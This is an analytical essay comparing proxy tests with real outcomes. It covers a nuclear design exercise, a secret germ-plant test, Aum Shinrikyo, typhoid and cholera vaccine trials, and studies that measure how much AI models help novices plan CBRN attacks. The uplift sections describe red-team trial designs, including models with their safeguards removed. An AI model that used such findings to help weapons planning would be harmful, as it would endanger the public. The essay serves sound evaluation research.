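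Other features of the experiment made design harder than it would be for a real government. Two of the physicists worked half-time, and none could discuss ideas with experienced colleagues, which Frank considered a vital part of such work. The team also chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was a more interesting problem. By their own account, they could have submitted the simpler design much sooner. Eby and Germain remarked that a government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem. The experiment therefore probably overstates how long a determined state with equally able physicists would need to produce a first design.

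The experiment also did not measure how much secrecy slows such a country down. That would have required a comparison team of similar physicists with access to classified documents. If that team had finished in two months, the delay from secrecy would have been more than two years, but if it had also needed two and a half years, there would have been almost no delay. The team without access would have produced the same result in either case.

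The experiment represents terrorists less well. Wellerstein points out that a much smaller explosion could serve their purpose, so they would have little reason to attempt such a complicated design. The design therefore makes the Livermore task too hard to represent terrorism, while the assumptions about materials and manufacturing make it too easy. Selden later said that a terrorist group could develop a nuclear weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. This is plausible, but it leaves open how many groups meet both conditions.

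### A plant in the Nevada desert

Project BACUS tested some of the practical work that the Livermore rules had taken for granted. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency installed a small biological production site in a disused recreation hall at the Nevada Test Site. AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) reports that the equipment was commercially available and the project cost $1.6 million. The agency ran tests in November 1999 and August 2000. It used simulants, harmless bacteria that resemble a dangerous organism in some respects, and did not disperse them.

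*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) reported the Pentagon's view that the project showed how easily a terrorist or rogue nation could build such a plant. The American WMD Terrorism Research Center later went further, calling the project the first "hard evidence" that non-state actors could produce sophisticated biological weapons (quoted in Emptywheel, *Project BACUS Facility at Dugway Has Both Fermentation and Weaponization Capabilities*, 2011). The centre cited a 2001 book by Judith Miller, one of the three reporters who had reported the Pentagon's view.

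A government agency built the BACUS plant on government land, where the builders had nothing to fear from the police, and no non-state actor took part. According to *Nevada Test Site*, a profile on GlobalSecurity.org, the agency chose the building because its location was secure. The agency's spokeswoman, Major Linda Ritchie, said the agency chose the site for its realistic environment. The room may well have resembled one that a small group would use, but the closed military area around it was not realistic.

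The project was secret, and Miller and colleagues found that the Pentagon had not reported it even to the White House. If outsiders had discovered it, officials would have faced awkward questions rather than the arrest a terrorist group would face. A clandestine group risks exposure each time it orders equipment, asks a specialist for advice or recruits someone who might talk. A government team can replace a broken part or bring in another expert without that worry.

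The tests covered only a step in the middle of a biological attack. Using a simulant made the exercise safe but also easier, because the team didn't have to obtain a dangerous organism or work near one. The team also released nothing, so the tests could not show whether the product would have worked as a weapon.

Much less is public about the BACUS team than about the three physicists. Ritchie acknowledged that the work required technical knowledge and would be difficult for someone like her, without a technical background. She could not tell reporters how many people had worked there or whether the tests had produced any results. The public record does not show whether the team's members were experienced specialists, in which case their success would be little evidence of what amateurs could do, or had only basic training, which would make the result more worrying.

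BACUS was better suited to its official purpose, which was to find out whether such a plant gives off signs that outsiders could detect. The direction of bias is easier to work out here, because the builders made no effort to hide the plant. If instruments missed it, they would probably also miss a similar plant that was hidden. Detecting it would be a less useful result, because a real group might conceal the signs that gave the test plant away. The agency has kept these findings secret.

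The public evidence supports the claim that a government team could build and run a small plant with ordinary commercial equipment. That matters to officials who hope to prevent such plants by restricting a few specialised products. The claim that a terrorist group could easily do the same requires evidence about terrorist groups, and some of that evidence already existed when BACUS began its tests.

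### Aum Shinrikyo

In 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. The cult had also tried and failed to make biological weapons. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls this effort the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered. It offers a field check on BACUS, meaning a comparison of a proxy's result with what happened under target conditions. The check is rough because the cult was attempting a whole weapon and the agency only one stage of production.

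Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) studied the cult's chemical and biological work, and the difficulties it met, in *Aum Shinrikyo*. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the research as based on extensive interviews with key members, including some on death row. They knew things no outside expert could have known. But they were recalling events from many years earlier, and those sentenced to death may have had reasons to slant their accounts of what they did and intended.

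CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the research, as saying that biological work requires "a hands-on feel" for growing bacteria, whereas an appropriately trained person making a chemical weapon can follow a recipe. The cult's record fits this explanation. Both efforts took place in the same secretive organisation, so secrecy alone can't explain why only the chemical one produced a weapon. But one group's history cannot rule out luck or differences between the people who did the work.

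The sarin attack is also a reason not to assume that real groups always do worse than an exercise suggests. An analyst who dismissed Aum as a strange, secretive cult would have been right about its biological weapons but badly wrong about its chemical ones.

Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 40% chance of at least one success. But a group that lacks a necessary skill may fail for the same reason every time, in which case ten attempts are hardly better than one. An exercise that ends after two tests cannot show which pattern a determined group would follow.

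Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts in this category: Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. If the FBI was right, the sender was far more like the people governments recruit for such exercises than like members of a cult. Two such different cases cannot provide a reliable success rate, which is a problem for evaluators who use the record of past attacks as a threshold.

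### Knowledge that written instructions leave out

Frank told officials at the Livermore briefings that many people after the Second World War had believed the atomic bomb had a secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper. He granted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but thought most technical people would find knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer. The National Security Archive connects his remark with tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to pass on in writing.

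The experiment is only limited evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge. Three newcomers produced a design from documents and written answers, but the rules excused them from building it, and much of the tacit knowledge in a weapons programme concerns making things.

State programmes provide evidence about the part the physicists skipped. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It found that developing biological weapons was slow, difficult and expensive, and that programmes rarely achieved the expected results however much a government invested. Many of these programmes had the advantages that distinguish proxies from terrorists, including trained staff, salaries and official protection. If well-supported scientists often fell short, a proxy team's success at one stage is weak evidence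 that even an equally capable group would complete the rest.

The reasons were partly organisational. In an earlier article of the same name, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that management, the organisation of work and the social environment can advance a programme or hold it back, and that they constrained Aum and South Africa's smaller programme much as they did larger ones. Secrecy also restricts how knowledge spreads among the people who need it. The physicists at Livermore faced a mild version of this restriction, because the rules kept them from talking to experienced colleagues. They did not have to cope with rival factions or a leader who might punish them for reporting a failure.

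This evidence has its own biases. Veterans of a weapons programme may overrate how hard their skills are to replace. Governments also expected the results of a military programme, while a terrorist group might settle for much less, as Wellerstein argued about nuclear weapons. Results that disappointed a state therefore don't prove that a smaller group would fail at something less ambitious.

Tacit knowledge is also a problem for the experts who judge such exercises. According to an article published by Harvard's Belfer Center, a US biosecurity advisory board reviewing controversial research on H5N1 bird flu could not assess the practical skills behind the experiments. The board needed to understand these skills to judge whether a terrorist group could repeat the work. Experts who see only a written plan face much the same problem, because they can check its claims more easily than its author's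 ability to carry it out.

George Mason University's (2024) summary of a podcast with Ouagrham-Gormley applies her argument to AI. According to the summary, new technologies, including AI, do not overcome the knowledge barrier because they require new expertise to solve the problems they create. That is a reasonable inference from earlier technologies, but the historical programmes cannot test it, because their members had no AI model to consult when an experiment went wrong. The evidence has to come from people who use AI models while doing practical work, as novices have in recent laboratory trials.

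## Vaccine trials that infect volunteers, checked against field trials

Vaccine research allows much closer field checks than Aum Shinrikyo provided for Project BACUS. Researchers sometimes test the same vaccine twice, first on volunteers they deliberately infect and later on people who might catch the disease in daily life.

In a human challenge trial, healthy volunteers receive either a vaccine or a control, and doctors then infect them and look after them until they recover. In a field trial, researchers vaccinate people where the disease is common and wait to see who falls ill. Field trials are closer to the conditions in which a vaccine will be used, but *Antibody-Based Correlates of Protection against Cholera* points out that cases among unvaccinated people are sometimes too rare to show whether the vaccine works.

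Both designs measure efficacy, the proportion of illness that the vaccine prevents:

$$\text{efficacy} = 1 - \frac{\text{rate of illness with the vaccine}}{\text{rate of illness without it}}$$

If 40 of 100 people in the control group fall ill and 10 of 100 in the vaccine group do, the efficacy is 75%.

### The Oxford typhoid trial

Typhoid fever is a bacterial infection that kills more than 100,000 people a year, mostly in places with unsafe water and poor sanitation. By 2017 the World Health Organization (WHO) was considering a new conjugate vaccine against it, though nobody had yet measured the vaccine's efficacy. Conjugate vaccines like this one join a sugar from the bacterium's outer coat to a protein so that they also work in infants.

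*Efficacy and immunogenicity of a Vi-tetanus toxoid conjugate vaccine* (Jin, Gibani and colleagues, 2017) reports a challenge trial in Oxford. The researchers considered 1,486 people and enrolled 112 healthy adults who had never had typhoid or a typhoid vaccine and had never lived for long where the disease is common. They randomly assigned the volunteers to receive the conjugate vaccine, an older vaccine made from the Vi sugar alone, or a meningitis vaccine as the control. About a month later, the volunteers swallowed typhoid bacteria. Staff saw them every day for two weeks and gave them antibiotics on diagnosis, or on day 14 if they had not fallen ill.

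The doctors intervened early, much as SERE instructors do, so the trial cannot show how dangerous typhoid is. But every group had the same safeguards, and efficacy is a ratio between groups, so much of the safeguards' effect should cancel out.

To make sure that nobody went untreated, the researchers also defined typhoid broadly, as either a fever of at least 38°C for 12 hours or typhoid bacteria in the blood. By this definition, 24 of 31 volunteers in the control group (77%) developed typhoid, compared with 13 of 37 who had the conjugate vaccine (35%). The vaccine's efficacy was 54.6% (95% confidence interval 26.8% to 71.8%).

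Jin and colleagues then tried a definition of typhoid closer to what a clinic would see, a fever of at least 38°C followed by bacteria in the blood. The efficacy rose to 87.1%, with a confidence interval from 47.2% to 96.9%. Results from the same volunteers could therefore support a claim that the vaccine prevents about half of typhoid cases or nearly nine in ten, depending on the definition used.

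The team chose the second definition after looking at the data, which is usually a reason for distrust because researchers who try several definitions may report the one that gives the best result. But an earlier challenge trial had used the same definition for a different typhoid vaccine and found an efficacy of 80%, similar to the results of field studies. Jin and colleagues also predicted in print that the conjugate vaccine's efficacy would probably be higher than 54.6% in countries with typhoid.

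### The same vaccine in Nepal and Malawi

Field trials soon tested that prediction. Shakya, Voysey and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of typhoid conjugate vaccine in Nepal*, followed 20,019 children for two years after they received either the conjugate vaccine or a meningitis vaccine. A trial in Malawi enrolled 28,130 children and made the same comparison. *Safety and Efficacy of a Typhoid Conjugate Vaccine in Malawian Children* (Patel, Patel and colleagues, 2021) reported its first results, and *Efficacy of typhoid conjugate vaccine* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reported its final results after a median follow-up of 4.3 years.

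| Trial | What counted as a case | Cases with the vaccine | Cases in the control group | Efficacy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Lasting fever, or bacteria in the blood | 13 of 37 | 24 of 31 | 54.6% (26.8 to 71.8) |
| Oxford | Fever, then bacteria in the blood | 2 of 37 (inferred) | 13 of 31 (inferred) | 87.1% (47.2 to 96.9) |
| Nepal, 2 years | Typhoid confirmed by a blood test | 13 | 62 | 79.0% (61.9 to 88.5) |
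| Malawi, 18–24 months | Typhoid confirmed by a blood test | 12 | 62 | 80.7% (64.2 to 89.6) |
| Malawi, median 4.3 years | Typhoid confirmed by a blood test | 24 | 110 | 78.3% (66.3 to 86.1) |

Nobody has a field check like this for AI misuse. The field trials show that the main result from Oxford was too low, as Jin and colleagues had expected. The intervals overlap, and by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Oxford and Nepal about one time in twenty. But the result from Malawi was almost the same as the one from Nepal, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

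The second Oxford estimate came closer, but it rests on few cases. The published efficacy and interval match two cases among the 37 volunteers given the conjugate vaccine and 13 among the 31 in the control group. One more case in the vaccine group would have lowered the efficacy from 87% to 81%. The interval is so wide that a field result of 50% would also have agreed with the estimate.

The challenge trial was faster. Among the 68 volunteers in the conjugate and control groups, 37 developed typhoid within two weeks, whereas the Nepal trial needed some 20,000 children and two years to record 75 cases. But the challenge trial could not show how long protection lasts, because the Oxford researchers infected the volunteers only once, about a month after vaccination. The evidence that a single dose still works after four years comes from the children in Malawi.

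### Why the definition changed the result

In Oxford, staff took blood from every volunteer every day, including those who felt well. Clinics in Nepal and Malawi tested children who had a fever, and those in Malawi also tested children who had gone to hospital with a history of fever. The daily tests could find mild infections that a field trial would have missed.

The vaccine seems to make typhoid milder as well as rarer. All 13 diagnosed volunteers in the conjugate group had bacteria in their blood, but only six people in the whole group of 37 reached 38°C. In the control group of 31, 24 had bacteria in their blood and 17 reached 38°C. Counting any fever of 38°C or higher as a case would have given an efficacy of about 70%. The broad definition counted a brief, silent infection in a vaccinated person as a failure of the vaccine, although that person might never have gone to a clinic.

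Early treatment complicates this explanation, because some volunteers received antibiotics as soon as a blood test was positive and might otherwise have developed a fever later. Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis with a model that allowed for people whose blood test turned positive before any fever, and the result did not change.

The choice of outcome mattered in the field too. In Nepalese children, Shakya and colleagues found an efficacy of 86.7% against confirmed typhoid with at least three days of fever. When they counted all the cases that clinic staff suspected were typhoid, there were 417 with the vaccine and 415 without it, an efficacy of about zero. Many of those children probably had other infections with similar symptoms, which a typhoid vaccine can't prevent. A trial that relied on clinical suspicion alone would have failed to show the vaccine's benefit, even with the right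 people in the right place.

For the older vaccine, the narrow definition barely changed the Oxford trial's efficacy estimate, which was 52.0% on the broad definition and 52.3% on the narrow one. Field trials had put efficacy at 69% in the first year. With so few cases in the Oxford trial, the narrow estimate could easily be wrong by enough to account for that gap. But the small change suggests that something besides the definition may also have made vaccines look worse in the challenge trial.

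One possible explanation for the difference between the challenge and field results is the dose. The volunteers swallowed the bacteria after a drink that neutralised their stomach acid, and the 77% infection rate in the control group suggests heavier exposure than most people get in daily life. In challenge trials some 60 years earlier, large doses had overwhelmed vaccines that were known to work. Another possible explanation is previous exposure. Many people in countries with typhoid have been exposed to the bacterium before, and a vaccine may strengthen immunity they already have.

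Infecting volunteers a month after vaccination, when antibody levels are high, should have raised the estimate of the vaccine's efficacy. In this case, the field results show that the biases towards a low estimate were stronger. An older vaccine in the trial helped to reveal this even before those results arrived. Researchers already knew how well it worked in the field, so its trial result gave them an idea of how severe the Oxford test was.

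### Deciding before the field results

WHO's advisory group recommended typhoid conjugate vaccines in October 2017, a month before the Nepal trial vaccinated its first child. According to *Controlled human infectious models*, a review of typhoid challenge studies, the Oxford trial provided key data for the decision.

On its own, the Oxford trial of 112 adults based in Britain would have been weak evidence for vaccinating infants in Asia and Africa, but other studies provided part of what was missing. An earlier conjugate vaccine had shown 89% efficacy among young children in Vietnam. Other studies had found that conjugate vaccines produced antibodies in infants and that the antibodies could last for years. The Oxford trial added direct evidence that the vaccine it tested protected people from infection.

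A shared biological mechanism connects these results. The same species of bacterium infects an adult in Oxford and a child in Kathmandu, and protection from this type of vaccine depends mainly on antibodies. If the child produces similar antibodies, there is reason to expect similar protection. No such mechanism connects the physicists at Livermore with a terrorist group, whose success would also depend on money, trust and secrecy.

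Antibody levels are still an imperfect measure of protection. Across the Oxford trial, volunteers with higher levels were less likely to develop typhoid, but within the conjugate group, Jin and colleagues found no significant difference in levels between those who fell ill and those who didn't. In the Nepal trial, average antibody levels had fallen by 18 months to about an eighth of their one-month level, yet Shakya and colleagues found no significant loss of protection in the second year. Anyone who assumed efficacy was proportional to antibody levels would have expected the vaccine to fail quickly.

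Most of the Oxford trial's known biases made the vaccine look less effective, so, unlike the SERE record, the trial gave a cautious estimate of efficacy (54.6%) to people deciding whether to use the vaccine.

### A cholera vaccine for travellers

Cholera causes watery diarrhoea that can kill within hours through dehydration, but promptly replacing fluids reduces deaths to under 1%. This effective treatment makes it possible to run challenge trials, which infect volunteers. Such trials were the main evidence of efficacy for Vaxchora, a live, weakened cholera vaccine that people drink, which the US drug regulator approved in 2016.

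Managed Healthcare Executive's *First US cholera vaccine available* describes a trial with 197 volunteers, in which 68 vaccinated people and 66 who had taken a placebo swallowed cholera bacteria. Efficacy was 90% among those infected ten days after vaccination and 80% among those infected after three months. *Cholera Vaccine* (Collins, Ryan and colleagues, 2022), which sets out the recommendations of a US government advisory committee, explains that the trial defined a case as more than three litres of diarrhoea in total. Losing that much fluid is a direct measure of the danger, so the result needed less interpretation than one based on infections without symptoms.

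The FDA, the US regulator, approved the vaccine only for people travelling to areas with cholera. According to the prescribing information, its effectiveness has not been established in people who live in such areas or who have immunity from earlier exposure. The volunteers were American adults who, like most American travellers, had never had cholera, but people who grew up around the disease may have had it.

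A field trial among travellers would have been nearly impossible. US health authorities recorded only 56 travel-linked cases of cholera from 2012 to 2018, so even a very large trial might have ended with no cases in either group.

The claim's time limits also match the intervals tested in the challenge trial. Collins and colleagues advise travellers to take the vaccine at least ten days before they arrive, the shortest interval tested. They say protection beyond three months, the longest interval, is unknown.

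The challenge trial's volunteers were between 18 and 45, but the FDA first approved the vaccine for adults up to 64 and in 2020 extended the approval to children from the age of two. The evidence for these added groups was that the vaccine produced antibodies about as often as in the younger adults. Antibodies were thus a proxy for the challenge trial, which was itself a proxy for real exposure. The advisory committee rated the evidence of protection as moderate in certainty for children and high for adults. That seems fair, since no study had directly tested whether the vaccine protects children.

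### Where the cholera result did not carry over

By 2016 there was already a strong reason to exclude people living where cholera is endemic, meaning constantly present. An earlier version of the same vaccine had been tested in a large randomised field trial in one such place, Jakarta, Indonesia. *Geographic disparities impacting oral vaccine performance* (Burke, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) contrasts that trial with US challenge trials, in which the vaccine's efficacy was 90% to 95% after one month. In Jakarta, a single dose showed no efficacy over four years among participants aged 2 to 41, and separate analyses of shorter periods and of each age group found no significant effect either.

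The suspected reason is previous exposure. A live oral vaccine has to survive in the gut long enough to provoke a response, and antibodies from an earlier infection may prevent that. The Jakarta data fit this explanation. Antibody levels rose clearly after vaccination in 86% of participants who started with low levels, compared with 42% of those who started with high levels.

The same vaccine did much better on Pohnpei, a Pacific island where cholera was not endemic. Burke and colleagues report that it was 79% effective there after a mass vaccination during an outbreak. Like the American volunteers, the islanders had little previous exposure to cholera. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial, because researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people afterwards, and those groups may have differed in other ways.

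*Cholera*, a review of immunity to the disease, suggests that high vaccine coverage could instead have hidden a real effect in the Jakarta trial. If enough people in an area take a working vaccine, cholera spreads less and their unvaccinated neighbours benefit too, so the difference between the groups shrinks. The trial's null result therefore doesn't prove that the vaccine gave no protection, but it does mean that nobody could rely on the American figures to promise protection in Jakarta.

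Previous exposure may have helped the typhoid vaccine in the field, but it is the main suspected cause of the cholera vaccine's failure. An injected vaccine can build on immunity that a person already has, while the same kind of immunity can block a live vaccine in the gut. A researcher would have needed to know how each vaccine works, not only that the volunteers had never been exposed to the disease, to tell whether the challenge result was too high or too low.

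A single field trial can also mislead. Burke and colleagues describe two trials in Peru of another oral cholera vaccine, made from killed bacteria. The vaccine had 86% efficacy over a short period among military recruits but none in the first year of a large community trial. After a booster dose, efficacy in the community reached 61% in the second season. A challenge result could have appeared confirmed or refuted, depending on which of these trials it was checked against.

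Even a successful field trial may not predict results in another country. Vaccines against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in young children, had more than 90% efficacy against severe illness in early trials in countries such as the United States and Finland. Later trials in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia found efficacy below 70%, and some found it below 40%. The lower percentage can still mean a larger benefit, because rotavirus puts far more children in hospital in those regions. For example, preventing 40% of 1,000 hospital admissions avoids 400 admissions, compared with 90 from preventing 90% of 100.

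## Recruited novices who write attack plans

Evaluators who study AI and weapons can't safely have participants carry out an attack or later check their results in the field, so they most often test planning. Participants write down how they would carry out an attack, and experts grade the plans. Some participants use an AI model and the internet, while others use only the internet. In the most careful version of this test, the graders don't know which group wrote which plan.

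Studies in which novices write attack plans require no dangerous material, and a plan can cover a whole attack, whereas a laboratory trial covers only a few steps. Their weakness is that graders can only give an opinion on whether a plan would work, because nobody will carry it out.

### RAND's experiment with the models of 2023

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, reported an early experiment at RAND. They assigned one of four scenarios to each of 15 three-person teams. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Four teams had only the internet, while the other 11 also had the summer 2023 version of one of two language models, which the report doesn't name.

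Most of the participants were not novices. The 12 main teams consisted of researchers, and the organisers wanted each team to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. Two extra teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and a third extra team was highly experienced with language models.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, graded each plan from 1 to 9. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, so a plan that was strong in one area but very weak in the other scored low overall. For example, scores of 5 and 1 give 2.2, while two scores of 3 give 3.

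Among the 12 main teams, those with a model averaged 3.30 and those without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The experiment was too small to estimate the effect precisely. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting the observed gap would require ten times as many teams.

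The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than the model. The highest score (5.24) and the lowest (1.25) came from two of the extra teams, which had the same model and scenario. Only four experts graded the top plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team that wrote it had also drawn mainly on the academic literature rather than the model.

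The study provides the least evidence about novices. Both teams that knew little biology had access to a model, and no comparable team worked without one, so the two teams' poor scores don't show whether the model helped them.

One of the models had safeguards that blocked so many detailed questions that most teams using it went back to search engines. That model's null result may partly reflect those refusals, and someone with an unrestricted version could do better.

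Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time. The p-value alone can't support that conclusion, but the chat logs also contained no important help, and none of the grades reached the satisfactory range. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had gone further and announced that language models did not increase the risk of an attack, when the study had examined only plans.

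Walsh had a similar complaint about an OpenAI experiment in which participants worked alone to find the information required for a single scenario. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, but critics pointed out that the difference would have been statistically significant without a correction OpenAI applied. The scoring was also harsh, because participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones and could score about as badly as someone who had found nothing.

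### Anthropic's trial and a precautionary decision

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a trial with a different result in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten outside contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic does not say in its account whether the graders knew which group had written each plan.

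The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divided each group's score by the control group's and reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Its threat analysis had set the limit for acceptable risk at 2.8 times and the level for significant additional risk at 5 times. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the danger.

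No model could have reached a ratio of 5 on this test, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans from everyone with the model would have given a ratio of only 4. If the control group had scored 15%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given a ratio of 4.2. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends this ratio as the main measure of uplift because it allows comparisons between different tasks. But an evaluator who sets a limit in advance needs to know roughly how well the control group will do.

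The groups were also too small to place Opus 4 on one side of the limit. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points for both the control group's average and the Opus 4 group's average. If these margins are standard deviations and each group had nine members, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, the interval is wider.

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company launched Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards against weapons-related misuse and theft of the model, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The planning trial was one of several reasons for this decision. Deloitte specialists who questioned Opus 4 also found that it increased the risk in some parts of the process, and the model did better than earlier ones on automated virology tasks.

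A weak proxy can justify a precaution like this, because Anthropic needed only a reasonable doubt that Opus 4 was safe without the extra protection. Epoch AI takes a similar view in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* It considers the companies' tests poor evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but thinks Anthropic was largely justified because the tests make the broader risk plausible.

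Anthropic used the same trial to support the opposite conclusion about Sonnet 4. It released that model under its ordinary safeguards and cited the lower uplift as part of the evidence that the model did not need more. But the participants had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one. That would make the released model look safer than it is. Anthropic did not expect further testing to change its decision, and Sonnet 4 was also well below Opus 4 in its other tests.

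Every participant's plan had at least one critical failure, including the plans by participants who had Opus 4. This is somewhat reassuring, because a plan with a critical failure presumably would not work as written. But a real group would have more than two days to find the mistake, and could keep consulting the model when something went wrong.

#### Why the two results differ

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) compares its trial with the RAND experiment and attributes the difference in results to better models. Models had improved, but the trials also differed in other ways. RAND's teams faced model refusals, which Anthropic had removed for its trial, and most RAND teams included someone with a background in biology.

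RAND also gave people much more time. One of its teams said the model "just saves time" and offered nothing beyond the literature. A tool like that would produce a large gain in two days and perhaps none in seven weeks, because the control group would eventually find the same papers. Short trials may therefore overstate how much a patient attacker would be helped. Separating the effect of the time limit from progress in the models would require testing old and new models under the same limit, which neither study did.

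### Amazon's trial in four weapon domains

Amazon's July 2026 study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, is much larger. It tested an unreleased model in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domains. The organisers invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 usable "red teams", each apparently one person.

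In three of the domains, the organisers required participants to have taken at least one college course in a relevant subject and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in the field. The nuclear domain had no minimum, but participants could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. Amazon's researchers argued that people below the minimum could not act on a model's instructions, and that people above the maximum could already plan an attack without them.

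They also argued that including experts would inflate the measured uplift. This is doubtful, because uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores, and experts would raise both. The limit on participants' expertise also excludes people whom other companies are concerned about. Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, but a biology graduate was too qualified for Amazon's biological trial.

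Participants did not choose a weapon or a target. The organisers assigned both, along with a budget and a persona of about one page, which described the attacker's life, motives and path to extremism. Each participant then wrote a plan in the first person as that attacker. There were three groups:

- The crossover group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second.
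- The control group planned without the model for one day.
- The treatment group planned with the model for one day.

Amazon measures generative uplift, the model's help in writing a plan from scratch, by comparing the treatment group with everyone who planned without the model. It measures revisionist uplift, the model's help in improving an existing plan, by comparing the crossover group's two versions.

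In the second comparison, nobody revised a plan without the model. The crossover group had four more hours to work on its plans, and most people improve a draft when they return to it the next day, so some of the revisionist uplift may have nothing to do with AI. The study could have estimated how much by bringing half the control group back for a second day to revise their plans without the model.

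At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. Organisers removed remarks that would have revealed this. Some measures were scores for accuracy or completeness, and others were estimates of the chance that a stage or the whole plan would succeed.

Amazon counted an uplift as material if the gain on at least one measure was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and equaled at least 10% of the measure's scale. Both conditions had to hold for generative and for revisionist uplift.

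| Domain | Material uplift | Model-assisted work rated expert-level | Chance of delivering the weapon (threshold) | Chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

Each chance is the average of the experts' estimates for plans written with the model. In the nuclear domain, the estimate covers only acquiring and smuggling material, because the scenario ended at that point.

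Only the radiological domain showed material uplift. The expert-level ratings passed Amazon's 10% threshold in every domain, but they cover only work done with the model. Without the same figure for the control group, it is impossible to tell how much of that quality came from the model.

#### Where the text and the tables disagree

Some of the study's figures do not match, but most of the mismatches are harmless. The conclusion gives 67 experts, while the recruitment section lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, 78 in total. The radiological and nuclear lists have 11 names each, and the researchers note that these were largely the same people. Counting the two lists as one gives 67. The group sizes add up to 531 instead of 527, a difference too small to affect the results. A note under the main table gives 70% as the threshold for success, but that figure belongs to a different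 criterion.

Another discrepancy matters more. Amazon's rule for material uplift requires a gain in both comparisons, but in discussing the radiological result, Amazon reports a significant gain only for plans written from scratch and names no measure that passed in both. If none did, the radiological result did not meet the rule, and the study found no material uplift in any domain.

The other concerns how participants were assigned to groups. A summary table lists the study as a randomised trial, but the description of the assignment mentions only that the organisers tried to balance the groups by experience with language models. With samples this large, random assignment tends to make groups alike in other characteristics too, such as scientific knowledge or effort, but balancing one characteristic doesn't guarantee this.

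#### A rule that could miss real help

Requiring a gain in both comparisons protects against false alarms, but it does not fit the threat very well because an attacker can choose when to use the model. If the model gives real help only to people starting from scratch, an attacker can still benefit by working that way. A gain in only one comparison is plausible, since Amazon reports that in at least one domain the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions.

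Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers running safety studies should worry more about missing a dangerous effect than about raising a false alarm. They advise publishing results both with and without a correction for multiple comparisons. By that standard, the three domains without material uplift are not clearly safe. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of existing plans, but not by enough in both comparisons to count as material uplift.

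In another respect, the rule makes an alarm easy to trigger, because a gain at any single stage of a plan is enough. Suppose a plan has four stages, each with a 50% chance of success, so the whole plan has about a 6% chance. Raising one stage to 60% would meet the 10% requirement but increase the whole plan's chance only to 7.5%.

### Grades as predictions

The experts who graded the plans in Amazon's study judged each stage as if all earlier stages had succeeded. They also had instructions not to mark down a brief plan if they were fairly certain that its author could have added more detail with more time. This is fair to participants, who had only six hours, but it means graders must infer what a person knows from text that an AI model may have worded.

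Vaccaro and colleagues suggest including a condition in which the model does the task alone, which none of these three trials did. If the model's own plan scores as well as the plans novices wrote with it, the trial has mostly measured the model's writing. The novices might understand little of what they submitted, and would then have trouble as soon as the work departed from the plan. If novices with the model score much higher than the model alone, they have contributed their own judgement.

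Assigning participants an attacker's persona also can't make them want what the attacker wants. One of RAND's four internet-only teams used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario, which a committed attacker would have no reason to do. That team scored the lowest of the four, which made the models look better in that comparison.

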